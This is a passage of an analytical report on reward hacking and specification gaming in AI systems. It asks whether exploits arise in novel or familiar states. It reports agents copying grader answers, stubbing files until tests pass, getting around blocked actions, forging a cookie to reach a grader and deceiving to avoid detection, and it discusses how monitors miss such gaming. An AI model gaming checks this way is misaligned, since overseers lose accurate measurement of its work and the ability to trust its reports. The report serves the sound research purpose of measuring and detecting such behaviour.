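Replacing the grader counts as old because GenProg had tampered with its own test years earlier. The other system that took a scorer's answer was an agent from the company Sakana AI, which also wrote kernels. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, one of its kernels did nothing. It received memory in which the reference program had left the right answer, and the checker accepted that answer as the kernel's output. The two systems reached the scorer's answer through different states. Legitimate kernels also receive recycled memory before they write to it, so Sakana's case is at least partly familiar, but they don't search the scorer's variables as the first system did.

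METR contrasts modern models with the boat-racing agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Neither that agent nor the evolved programs that overflowed the aircraft simulator could have known that they were gaming anything. The gaming involved familiar states in the boat race but novel ones in the simulator, so we can't infer from a lack of deliberateness which kind of state to expect.

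Modern models can often identify when a plan departs from what the user wanted. After o3 planned to take the scorer's answer, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hacks did fit what the user intended.

METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. With the original instructions, o3 planned to hack in 80 per cent of runs. The figure was 95 per cent when o3 was also asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. It was 70 per cent both when o3 was asked not to reward hack and when it was told that its work would help scientists working on Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs each, differences of this size could easily be chance. The environment and its weaknesses stayed the same, so the experiment measured how often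 o3 planned to use an exploit and did not vary the novelty of the states.

The same is true of peralice's results. On a test environment with a deliberate shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The shortcut's familiarity was the same in all four conditions.

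Other evidence of deliberateness is harder to interpret. AISI's researchers found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing and, when asked afterwards, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The system card for Mythos 5.2, the November successor to Mythos 5.1, reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts the model's internal signals represented the situation as a test and linked this to something the model did, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

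NIST's *Background* to the CAISI cases defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution spoils a measurement whether or not the model understood the rules. This report's definition of specification gaming works the same way, but it also excludes some deliberate behaviour. On one programming task, the agents METR tested often wrongly assumed they could find the answers somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, but there were no answers to read, so the attempt couldn't have satisfied the literal objective.

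METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, comes close to classifying incidents by more than one property. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report rated incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and by deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them or appear to. Overreach overlaps with novelty when an agent breaks out of a closed environment. But an agent also overreaches when it opens an ordinary file after the user has told it not to, even though opening a file leads to a very familiar state.

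### Long chains of ordinary steps

The essay on sophisticated and deliberate hacks argues that reward hacking has fundamentally changed. Older systems found exploits through random exploration, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then carry out a multi-step plan. Rogero takes a similar view and adds that agents often escalate when one approach is blocked. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that stores code, their agents tried other commands to get around the restriction.

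Planning can make a hack longer without making any step unusual. Suppose a hack takes eight steps, and honest workers who have got that far would take each next step one time in five. The chance that an honest worker completes the whole chain is then

0.2⁸ = 1 in 390,625.

Every step in this sequence is common, but no realistic record of honest work would contain the whole sequence. However, almost any run of eight or more steps, even in honest work, is unique if one compares exact sequences, so a hack isn't novel just because its sequence is rare.

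The coding rule is based on the effects of a model's steps, such as changed files, and those effects can build up. The same essay describes one such case from OpenAI's training runs. A model had to repair a software project and ran into an error involving Pandas, a widely used data library. It wrote a stub, a stand-in with little or no content, and then deleted 19 other files and replaced them with stubs until all the tests passed. Programmers often replace a library with a stub while testing, but they practically never deliver a project with 20 stubbed components, so the final state is novel even if the first replacement was not. The decoded BrowseComp answers also came from individually ordinary steps, such as searching, downloading and running a short script.

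Other chains consist entirely of familiar steps. In one of the runs that Cursor audited, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of the program already installed on the machine. The bug didn't appear, because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. This took several steps and some sensible reasoning, but a developer could have done all of it on a normal working day.

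Sophistication and deliberateness don't always increase together, either. The evolved radio on Krakovna's list was one of the most intricate exploits in any collection, but the program that produced it had no concept of a radio. Mythos Preview, a far more capable system, used a simpler exploit, knowingly repeating the same measurement until it got a favorable result by chance.

Evidence on whether cheating is becoming more frequent is mixed. According to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main suite of software tasks. Zhao and colleagues found less reward hacking in more capable models on SpecBench, and AISI found no clear relationship with capability. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate, cheated in about 30 per cent. However,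 some of Fable 5.2's reports misstated the numbers in its code, so a few cheating runs initially looked like grader mistakes. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Cursor's results are the most useful here because they show which kind of exploit became more common. Removing the version history and blocking most web access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Pro score by less than one point, but the newer Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7. GPT models generally had smaller drops. The newer Claude model depended much more on shortcuts than the older one, and nearly all of those shortcuts consisted of reading a web page or a project's history.

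## Do learned reward models fail mainly on unfamiliar inputs?

Coding agents mostly game fixed tests, and mostly in familiar states. The case that gaming involves unfamiliar states is strongest for learned reward models. A reward model has a definite set of training data, so researchers can measure how far an answer is from that data and check whether the model scores distant answers incorrectly.

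To build one, developers usually start with a language model that has learned to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

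If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 82 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

The comparisons constrain the scores only for answers like the ones people compared. Two reward models could agree on every pair in the data and still give opposite scores to a page of repeated nonsense, because nobody compared such a page. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a modest guarantee for familiar inputs. If a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards under that policy is at least 1 − ε. An ε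 of 0.2, for example, guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

A correlation of 0.8 still allows mistakes on ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as compressing many human values into a single number, so very different answers can get the same score. One of their examples pairs a valid proof with a fabricated argument, neither of which has to look unusual.

### Hacking measured from a base policy

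Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Requiring a positive correlation excludes cases where someone optimises the exact opposite of what they want, because that reward was never a proxy for the goal.

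They applied the definition to the traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot tasks, and to a version of the tomato garden in which standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The traffic base policy imitates a standard model of human driving, the pandemic policy imitates a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and the glucose policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. The chatbot's base policy is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the garden's is a trained agent that acts at random a tenth of the time.

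The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so a smaller negative number is an improvement.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised alone | Proxy with a χ² penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
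| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone did serious damage in every task. The last column shows results with a penalty that grows as the policy's occupancy measure moves away from the base policy's. With this penalty, the policy beat the base policy in all five tasks, but these results use the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and on the traffic task a penalty that was too weak barely reduced the hacking.

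The chatbot improved only slightly. In the median run, a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's answers to the base policy's in 52.8 per cent of comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the usual penalty, which is based on KL divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its median was 51.5 per cent, but in one run the figure fell to 11.9 per cent because the model had hacked the reward. KL divergence penalises answers that are rare under the base policy less heavily. If a policy gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the χ² penalty on it grows roughly in proportion to 1,000, while the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7.

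Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that hacking policies usually found states and actions that the base policy was very unlikely to reach and that had a high proxy reward but a low true reward. This is the most direct support for the first view, that exploits involve unexplored states.

The coding rule used for the public list gives a more mixed result. The sprinkler and a chatbot's nonsense are novel, and the traffic case is still undecided. In the glucose task, the agent earned points by giving slightly smaller insulin doses, and the proxy gave too little weight to the dangerous sugar levels that resulted, so this case is familiar on a strict reading. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions. Every lockdown level is an ordinary choice, but it's unclear how unusual the agent's sequence of choices became, so that case is undecided too.

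The novel share is therefore between two and four cases out of five. That range can't be generalised, because an earlier study had already used the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks as examples of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training so that hacking would occur when there was no penalty.

### Does the definition assume the answer?

The definition requires the two rewards to agree only in states the base policy visits, and lets them differ without limit elsewhere. It still allows failures in familiar states, but limits their size.

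Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for the error. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof shows that the average squared error under the base policy is exactly 1 − r². A state that takes up a share p of the base policy's time can therefore have an error of at most

√((1 − r²) / p).

With a correlation of 0.8, the error can be at most 1.9 standard deviations in a state that takes up 10 per cent of the time, 6 in one that takes up 1 per cent, and 600 in one that takes up a millionth. Very large errors can therefore occur only in rare states, though moderate ones can occur in any state.

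Moderate errors are enough for reward hacking, as a small example from Laidlaw and colleagues shows. They constructed it to prove a different point, that a penalty on actions alone can't guarantee an improvement. Here is the example with the correlation set to 0.8.

| State | Share of the base policy's time | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45% | +1 | +1 |
| B | 45% | −1 | −1 |
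| C | 5% | +1 | −1 |
| D | 5% | −1 | +1 |

An agent that starts in A, B or D stays there, while one in C can stay or move to D. The proxy is right 90 per cent of the time, but the agent's only choice involves the other 10 per cent. Optimising the proxy makes the agent leave C immediately, which raises D's share of steps from 5 per cent under the base policy to almost 10 per cent. The average proxy reward rises from 0 to nearly 0.1, and the average true reward falls from 0 to nearly −0.1. This is reward hacking by the definition, and the agent exploits a state that the base policy already visited.

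The behaviour hardly changes either, since χ² is only about 0.1. Laidlaw and colleagues' full bound limits how much harm such a small change can do. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

In words, a policy can do badly only to the extent that the product of the scoring errors under the base policy and the change in behaviour exceeds its gain on the proxy. Here the right-hand side is (0.1 − 0.19)/0.8, or about −0.11, so the actual loss of nearly 0.1 is close to the worst possible.

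Turning the bound round gives a useful result about severe failures. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and optimising the proxy costs ten standard deviations of true reward. Then χ² must be at least 178, which is possible only if the policy visits some combination of state and action at least 179 times as often as the base policy did. The base policy must have spent less than 0.6 per cent of its time there. Severe hacking therefore requires something the base policy did rarely, whatever the task, while mild hacking doesn't. (In a large environment, nearly every exact combination is that rare, so this is a weaker condition than it sounds.)

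The definition also excludes mild cases, because it counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. A chatbot that learns to pad its answers and flatter users doesn't qualify if it is still more useful than the base policy, so the results leave out familiar exploits of this kind.

The chatbot experiment is also limited by its "true" reward, which came from a second reward model with 8 billion parameters, while the proxy had 70 million. If both models give long answers higher scores, a longer answer counts as a real improvement. The experiment can detect only failures that the two models score differently, and their scores probably differ most on strange text. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

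### Hacked answers as outliers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether hacked answers look unusual. Their reward model, InfoRM, reduces each answer to 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training keeps information that helps predict people's preferences and discards the rest. The researchers recorded these numbers for answers produced before reinforcement learning, then measured how far later answers lay from the earlier ones.

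They used the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the list of numbers for one answer, μ is the average list for the earlier answers, and Σ records how much those numbers vary and how they vary together. For a single number, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a change of 10 in the first gives a distance of 10, but the same change in the second gives a distance of 1.

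If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom (which is different from the chi-squared divergence). We can then calculate the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out as a given one. Miao and colleagues call an answer an outlier if this probability is below a threshold such as 1 per cent. With 128 dimensions, ordinary answers typically have a distance of about 11.3, and the 1 per cent cut-off is about 13.0.

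Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were clear outliers, while the other answers after reinforcement learning stayed close to the answers from before it. When a standard reward model supplied the reward, the proportion of outliers was low at first and rose sharply later in training. Miao and colleagues present both findings as plots. The separation is easy to see, but the plots don't show what percentage of hacked answers were outliers, which is needed to estimate the novel share.

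The labels may also make the separation look cleaner than it is. GPT-4 decided which answers were hacked, and its instructions listed three faults: severe repetition, overcautiously refusing a harmless request, and wandering far off topic. An answer with one unnecessary paragraph would be labeled normal. The hacks that were labeled are therefore the ones most likely to be outliers. Needless refusals are common in chatbots, so some of these answers are unusual only compared with what the same model wrote before.

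The choice of distance measure mattered a great deal, because hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under ordinary straight-line distance in the same space. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in a standard reward model's internal space didn't reliably correspond to hacking, and they concluded that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's space. Whether an answer counts as novel can depend on the reward model, even when the models were trained on the same comparisons.

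Penalising the distance during training helped. With InfoRM as the reward model and Llama 2 as the language model, GPT-4 compared answers from a model trained with the distance penalty to answers from one trained with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the distance-penalty answers in 57 per cent of comparisons and the KL answers in 13 per cent. On harmlessness prompts, the gap was smaller, at 30 to 24.2 per cent.

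### Choosing the best of 512 answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. A language model writes N answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and raised N from 1 to 512. The true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct, so it did not depend on another model's scores.

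On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 per cent as the number of answers to choose from increased, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers.

The remedy lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. It predicts well for answers like those and badly for others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The penalised score is

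reward score − λ · (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues also tried ignoring the reward score and picking whichever answer had the lowest prediction error.

| Test | Reward score alone: peak, then at 512 | Score with penalty | Familiarity alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
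| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. According to Yu and colleagues, the decline occurred because the selected answers were increasingly atypical, fell outside the reward model's training data, and scored well for superficial reasons.

But every one of the 512 answers came from the same unmodified language model, so best-of-N can't choose anything that the model doesn't already write. Nor does the chosen answer have to be very rare. If 1 per cent of the model's answers have some feature that the reward model overrates, the chance that at least one of 512 has it is

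1 − 0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.994.

A reward model that gives much higher scores to answers with that feature could pick one nearly every time. If only one answer in 1,000 has the feature, the chance is still about 40 per cent. The fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with a reward model that gives high scores to features that appear fairly often in the answers.

The last column of the table raises another doubt, because familiarity alone beat the reward score alone on all three tests and beat the combination on two. Familiarity seems to be a decent measure of answer quality, perhaps because a capable model's typical answers tend to be correct and properly formatted. The penalty may therefore improve accuracy even where the reward model's mistake had nothing to do with novelty.

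In one of the paper's examples, Sarah has 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between David's and Raymond's amounts. The correct answer is 100 pounds. One wordy answer correctly calculated David's amount as 100 pounds, but took half of that for Raymond instead of half of Sarah's amount, and got a difference of 50. The reward model ranked this answer near the top of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

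That is a basic mistake, and long explanations are common, so this counts as a familiar failure under the coding rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty was large because the answer didn't follow the required format, which would mean the detector caught the mistake for an unrelated reason.

The detector's design also affected the results. When the small network learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's, final accuracy on GSM8K did not exceed 74.9 per cent at any penalty strength. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but gave worse final results than most of the smaller ones, apparently because it could also reproduce the representations of unfamiliar answers.

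### Errors on ordinary answers

Miao and colleagues also measured how often reward models agree with the recorded preferences. The table shows the range for standard reward models built on four language models. The first two tests come from the same datasets as the training comparisons.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Helpful (familiar) | 73.4–74.7% |
| Anthropic-Harmless (familiar) | 70.3–73.6% |
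| RewardBench | 64.9–77.3% |
| RM-Bench | 61.1–65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 57.6–60.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 40.6–53.9% |

Accuracy was generally lower on unfamiliar data, as the first picture predicts. The models were wrong about 25 to 30 per cent of the time on familiar data and 40 to 42 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar HelpSteer data, so the error rate on familiar data was roughly two thirds of the rate on HelpSteer. This comparison is rough because the tests also differ in difficulty, and people would probably disagree among themselves about some of the "errors".

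An optimiser can't do much with random errors in the scores of individual answers, but it can exploit errors that consistently favour the same feature. The standard example is length. Miao and colleagues explain that people often prefer more detailed answers, so reward models learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. They learn this bias from comparisons between ordinary answers. Llama 2 wrote considerably longer answers when trained against a standard reward model than against InfoRM, which is meant to discard such irrelevant features.

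Wang and colleagues call flattery, politeness and formatting "survivor features" because they remain visible after the reward model has compressed everything else away. They argue that an optimiser favours these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. OpenAI's goblin audit, described in the opening section, measured such a bias.

A policy can exploit the same reward model bias first with familiar answers and later with unfamiliar ones. Suppose the lengths of ordinary answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model gives a little extra credit for every word. Early in training, the policy might write 250 words where 200 would do. About one ordinary answer in six is at least that long, so a novelty detector would miss the exploit. With further training, the answers might reach 400 words. Only about one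 ordinary answer in 30,000 is that long, so a detector could flag them easily. Researchers who examine a policy only after heavy optimisation, or count only the answers bad enough for a judge to notice, will therefore find mostly unfamiliar hacks, even if the reward model scored ordinary answers wrongly from the start.

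## How far can the documented cases be trusted as a sample?

A sample gives a fair estimate of a share if every case had the same chance, or at least a known chance, of being included. None of the collections so far meets that condition. Somebody had to notice each case, recognise it as gaming, record it and publish it, and cases with novel states may get through those stages more or less often than cases without them.

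Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar funnel for public databases of harm involving AI. They explain that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. Biases at successive stages also multiply. Suppose only 20 per cent of all specification gaming involves novel states, but novel cases are twice as likely as familiar ones to get through each of three stages. They are then eight times as likely to get through all three, and their share of the published cases is

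(0.2 × 8) / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 67 per cent.

That is slightly above the highest estimate for Krakovna's list, even though the true share in this example is only 20 per cent.

### Surprising stories

Lists of anecdotes probably favour novel states, because a program that crashes a flight simulator's arithmetic makes a better story than one that overfits its tests. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers' mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had usually treated such results as a nuisance, fixed the bug and carried on.

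Without the 14 entries credited to that collection, the novel share on Krakovna's list falls by about five percentage points. This fits the expected bias, although a handful of entries could produce a difference that small by chance. A case can also be surprising even when its states are familiar, as in the boat race, which is probably the most famous case.

Databases built from news reports have the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, notes that the incidents the media report are likely to be surprising or controversial. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic and novel incidents to get into such databases most easily, and slow, subtle harms least easily.

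Technical papers can be selective too. *Incident-Arena* (2026) introduces a set of tasks for AI agents. It mentions reward hacking in many earlier versions of them and picks out a spectacular example. The designers had left out the criteria for a valid submission, and Claude Opus 5 used a forged cookie to try to run its own code in the separate container that held the grader.

### Gaming that nobody noticed

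Automated monitors might have the opposite bias, because the exploits that fixed rules miss may involve novel states more often than those they catch. The possible error is large even for the Reward Hacking Benchmark, whose rules were carefully checked. Thaman found no exploits in 50 supposedly clean runs, but at the 95 per cent confidence level this is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The rules flagged about 6.5 per cent of runs, so missed exploits could be nearly as common as detected ones. Based on the detected exploits alone, the share involving familiar states was estimated at 55 to 81 per cent. Including missed exploits could widen that range to between 30 per cent, if they were all novel, and 90 per cent, if they were all familiar.

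*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows that a new type of exploit can also consist of ordinary work. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records. Its visible score was the fraction of orders on its own list that it had marked complete, and it could edit the list. Two fixed rules caught every case in which the agent removed an unfinished order or marked an order complete without evidence. Kezendirane then scripted runs of an exploit that the rules didn't cover, in which the agent raised its score by adding orders nobody had asked for and completing them correctly.

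Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a language model acting as a monitor, flagged none of these runs in a first set of 5 or a later set of 25. Its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the visible score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders accurately but treated the run as an incomplete task. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 when given the full record of actions, but its explanations included events that hadn't happened.

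Other tests of language-model monitors suggest that gaming is harder to spot when it looks like honest work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that models struggled more with hacks that depend on what the code means than with those visible in its form. In *Terminal Wrench*, researchers rewrote agents' reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and detection got worse mainly for the categories closest to legitimate work, such as using a trivially simple method that happens to pass. The drop was small, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

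These results suggest that undetected gaming involves novel states less often than detected gaming does, which would make the true novel share lower than the share among published cases. Nobody can confirm this from published cases alone.

### What developers look for and publish

Developers and evaluators don't examine every run equally closely. METR (2025) found the unprompted examples of reward hacking in its MALT dataset through a mixture of human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of odd scores. A hack with a believable score and no telltale words would probably escape the last two methods.

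*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that counts based on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on how much the companies invest in detection, and that the companies' criteria may change over time. An increase in published cases therefore doesn't necessarily mean that gaming has become more common.

The effect on the novel share is less clear. A break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet, while a developer can fix a leaky test without telling anyone, so published cases probably overrepresent novel states. But companies also have reasons to withhold embarrassing cases or details that would help attackers, and those cases may be novel too. Published audits that count every hack found, such as Cursor's, avoid some of this selection, though companies still decide which audits to publish.

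### Ten types or 406 episodes?

Even with a complete record, the novel share could be large or small depending on whether researchers count types of exploit or episodes. Suppose they have seen six novel types once each and four familiar types a hundred times each. The novel share is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent, by type, but 6 out of 406, or about 1.5 per cent, by episode.

*Terminal Wrench* contains a milder real example. Its 11 category labels don't show whether each state was familiar, but three of them describe actions that are rare in honest work: replacing system programs, altering shared data through side channels, and manipulating timers or scores. Those three make up 27 per cent of the categories but only 15 per cent of the 6,447 labels that the researchers gave to hacking runs.

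Another weakness of counting types is that they have no natural boundaries. Dividing one of the four familiar types in the example into five kinds of hard-coding would lower the novel share from 60 to 43 per cent without any new evidence. Episodes are easier to define, but their number depends on how often somebody ran the task. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also warns that one product can generate many incidents and that incident databases may record related events separately.

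Researchers also have to decide whether failed attempts count. In 1,300 runs of long software tasks, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found at least one action that looked like an exploit in 13.8 per cent and a completed bypass of the checker in 10.2 per cent. None of those bypasses earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences caught all 132. If specification gaming has to satisfy the literal objective, those runs contain no confirmed cases.

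The choice of which runs to screen can change the mix of novel and familiar cases as well as the total. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first screened only coding runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them. A later audit added 8,413 shortcut attempts, about a quarter of the final total. Most were failures in which the model either emptied the test file without writing a solution, which is novel, or hard-coded answers that turned out wrong, which is familiar.

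### Would another coder agree?

A single coder gave all the verdicts on Krakovna's list, so there is no measure of how often a second would agree. The standard method is to have two people apply the same written rule independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two coders agree on every case and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose a second coder also called 24 of the 62 cases novel, 22 familiar and 16 undecided. Two coders assigning those verdicts at random would agree on about 34 per cent of cases. If the real coders agreed on 50 of the 62, or 81 per cent, kappa would be about 0.71.

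The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare, as novel cases are in some of the coding benchmarks. If two coders each called five of 100 exploits novel, but only two of those exploits were the same, they would agree on 94 of the 100 and kappa would be just 0.37.

The available agreement figures are for easier questions than whether a state was novel. Jiang and colleagues had people check 305 runs, with help from a language model but without seeing the existing labels. They matched the labels on whether a shortcut had occurred 97 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. Three software engineers working with Deshpande and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a run contained a hack. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a person and GPT-5.5 agreed in 87.3 per cent of 150 episodes on whether a model's reasoning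 about a hack was deceptive, but kappa was only 0.70.

Coders can disagree more when labels are finer. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) reports that agreement among three coders, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.76 for broad types of action and 0.71 for subtypes on one set of coding-agent runs. Novelty may be even harder to label consistently, because coders have to judge what other people would ordinarily have done.

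The judges in *Incident-Arena* agreed more about how suspicious runs were relative to each other than about which category each run belonged in. Coders could therefore make the task easier by rating on a scale how ordinary each state is, then applying a cut-off agreed beforehand. They should calculate kappa before discussing their differences, publish both sets of verdicts, and send disputed cases to a third coder or leave them undecided.

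Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because two people who read the same two-sentence description lack the same facts. They may also share hindsight bias, which Lehman and colleagues warn about. This is the tendency to find an outcome predictable once one knows about it. A coder who has just read how an exploit worked may overestimate how often ordinary behaviour would lead to it.

### The case against a single rate

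*EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, separates four mechanisms that researchers call reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment a program runs in, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality. It argues against pooling them because they are different things measured under different conditions. It also points out that finding failures by searching for them doesn't show how common they are without a model of how the searchers sampled.

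Recent results in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) support that caution. Four models each hacked 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in one existing benchmark, ImpossibleBench, but at most 2 per cent of those in another, EvilGenie. On a new benchmark with solutions and tests planted in a folder, GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four, although it had hacked least often on ImpossibleBench.

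Pooling hacks from different benchmarks would make the novel and familiar shares depend on how many runs each researcher did. Suppose 90 per cent of the hacks in one benchmark are familiar, compared with 20 per cent in another. With 100 hacks from each, the pooled familiar share is 55 per cent. With 100 from the first and 1,000 from the second, it is 26 per cent.

The opportunities in each task matter just as much. When the agents studied by Jiang and colleagues could edit the tests, 98.2 per cent of their shortcuts changed them. When the tests were read-only, none could. (The researchers' prompts encouraged shortcuts in both settings.)

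*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a report on reward hacking state its unit of analysis, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether closing the loophole stops the behaviour. A report on the share of cases involving novel states would also need to state its reference set and how rare a state must be to count as novel.

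Specification gaming will usually involve novel states when it works by manipulating the environment, and familiar ones when it works by exploiting visible tests. The overall share involving novel states therefore depends largely on how common each mechanism is in the setting of interest.

### How to measure the share properly

A proper study would start by defining that setting. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a suitable template, which is to count how many events occur in a certain period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity. For example, a study could count how many runs of a particular coding agent involved specification gaming in a given month, among the runs in which the work was judged by a test or score.

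The researchers would have competent people and programs do a random selection of the same tasks honestly, and use those runs as the reference set. They could define a novel state as one that occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of honest runs. If a kind of state never appears in 300 honest runs, its true rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for Thaman's 50 clean runs. The researchers would fix the reference set and threshold before looking at any gaming, so that they couldn't adjust either one to suit the cases they found.

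Researchers would then draw runs at random and keep full logs of commands, file changes and results. Reading every log would be a lot of work, but they could use a monitor to help choose which logs to read and still account for the hacks it misses. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers would read all 500, plus a random 500 of the other 9,500, and count each hack in the second group as 19, because each run in that group represents 19 unflagged runs.

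Kezendirane's labelling method would help decide whether a score depended on a particular state. The researchers would replay a run's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, undo only the suspected manipulation, and check whether the score fell. This method also separates gaming from honest mistakes that happen to score well.

Measuring a share to within 5 percentage points requires up to about 384 independent hacks. At Thaman's average rate of 6.5 per cent, finding that many would take about 5,900 runs. Jiang and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of runs when it was not encouraged to. At that rate, finding 384 would take about 43,000 runs.

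Repeated runs of one task would add less information than their number suggests, because an agent often finds the same trick again. If each task supplied 20 hacks, and the correlation between their verdicts was 0.5, then 384 hacks would give only about as much information as 37 independent ones. It would be much better to run many tasks a few times each.

*Terminal Wrench* already includes 2,352 honest runs alongside its 3,632 hacks. Two coders could use the honest runs as a reference set to measure the share of hacks that involved novel states. The result wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers asked for the hacks and chose the tasks because agents could hack them. But counts would replace guesses about what honest agents "practically never" do.

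## How much specification gaming could a novelty detector catch?

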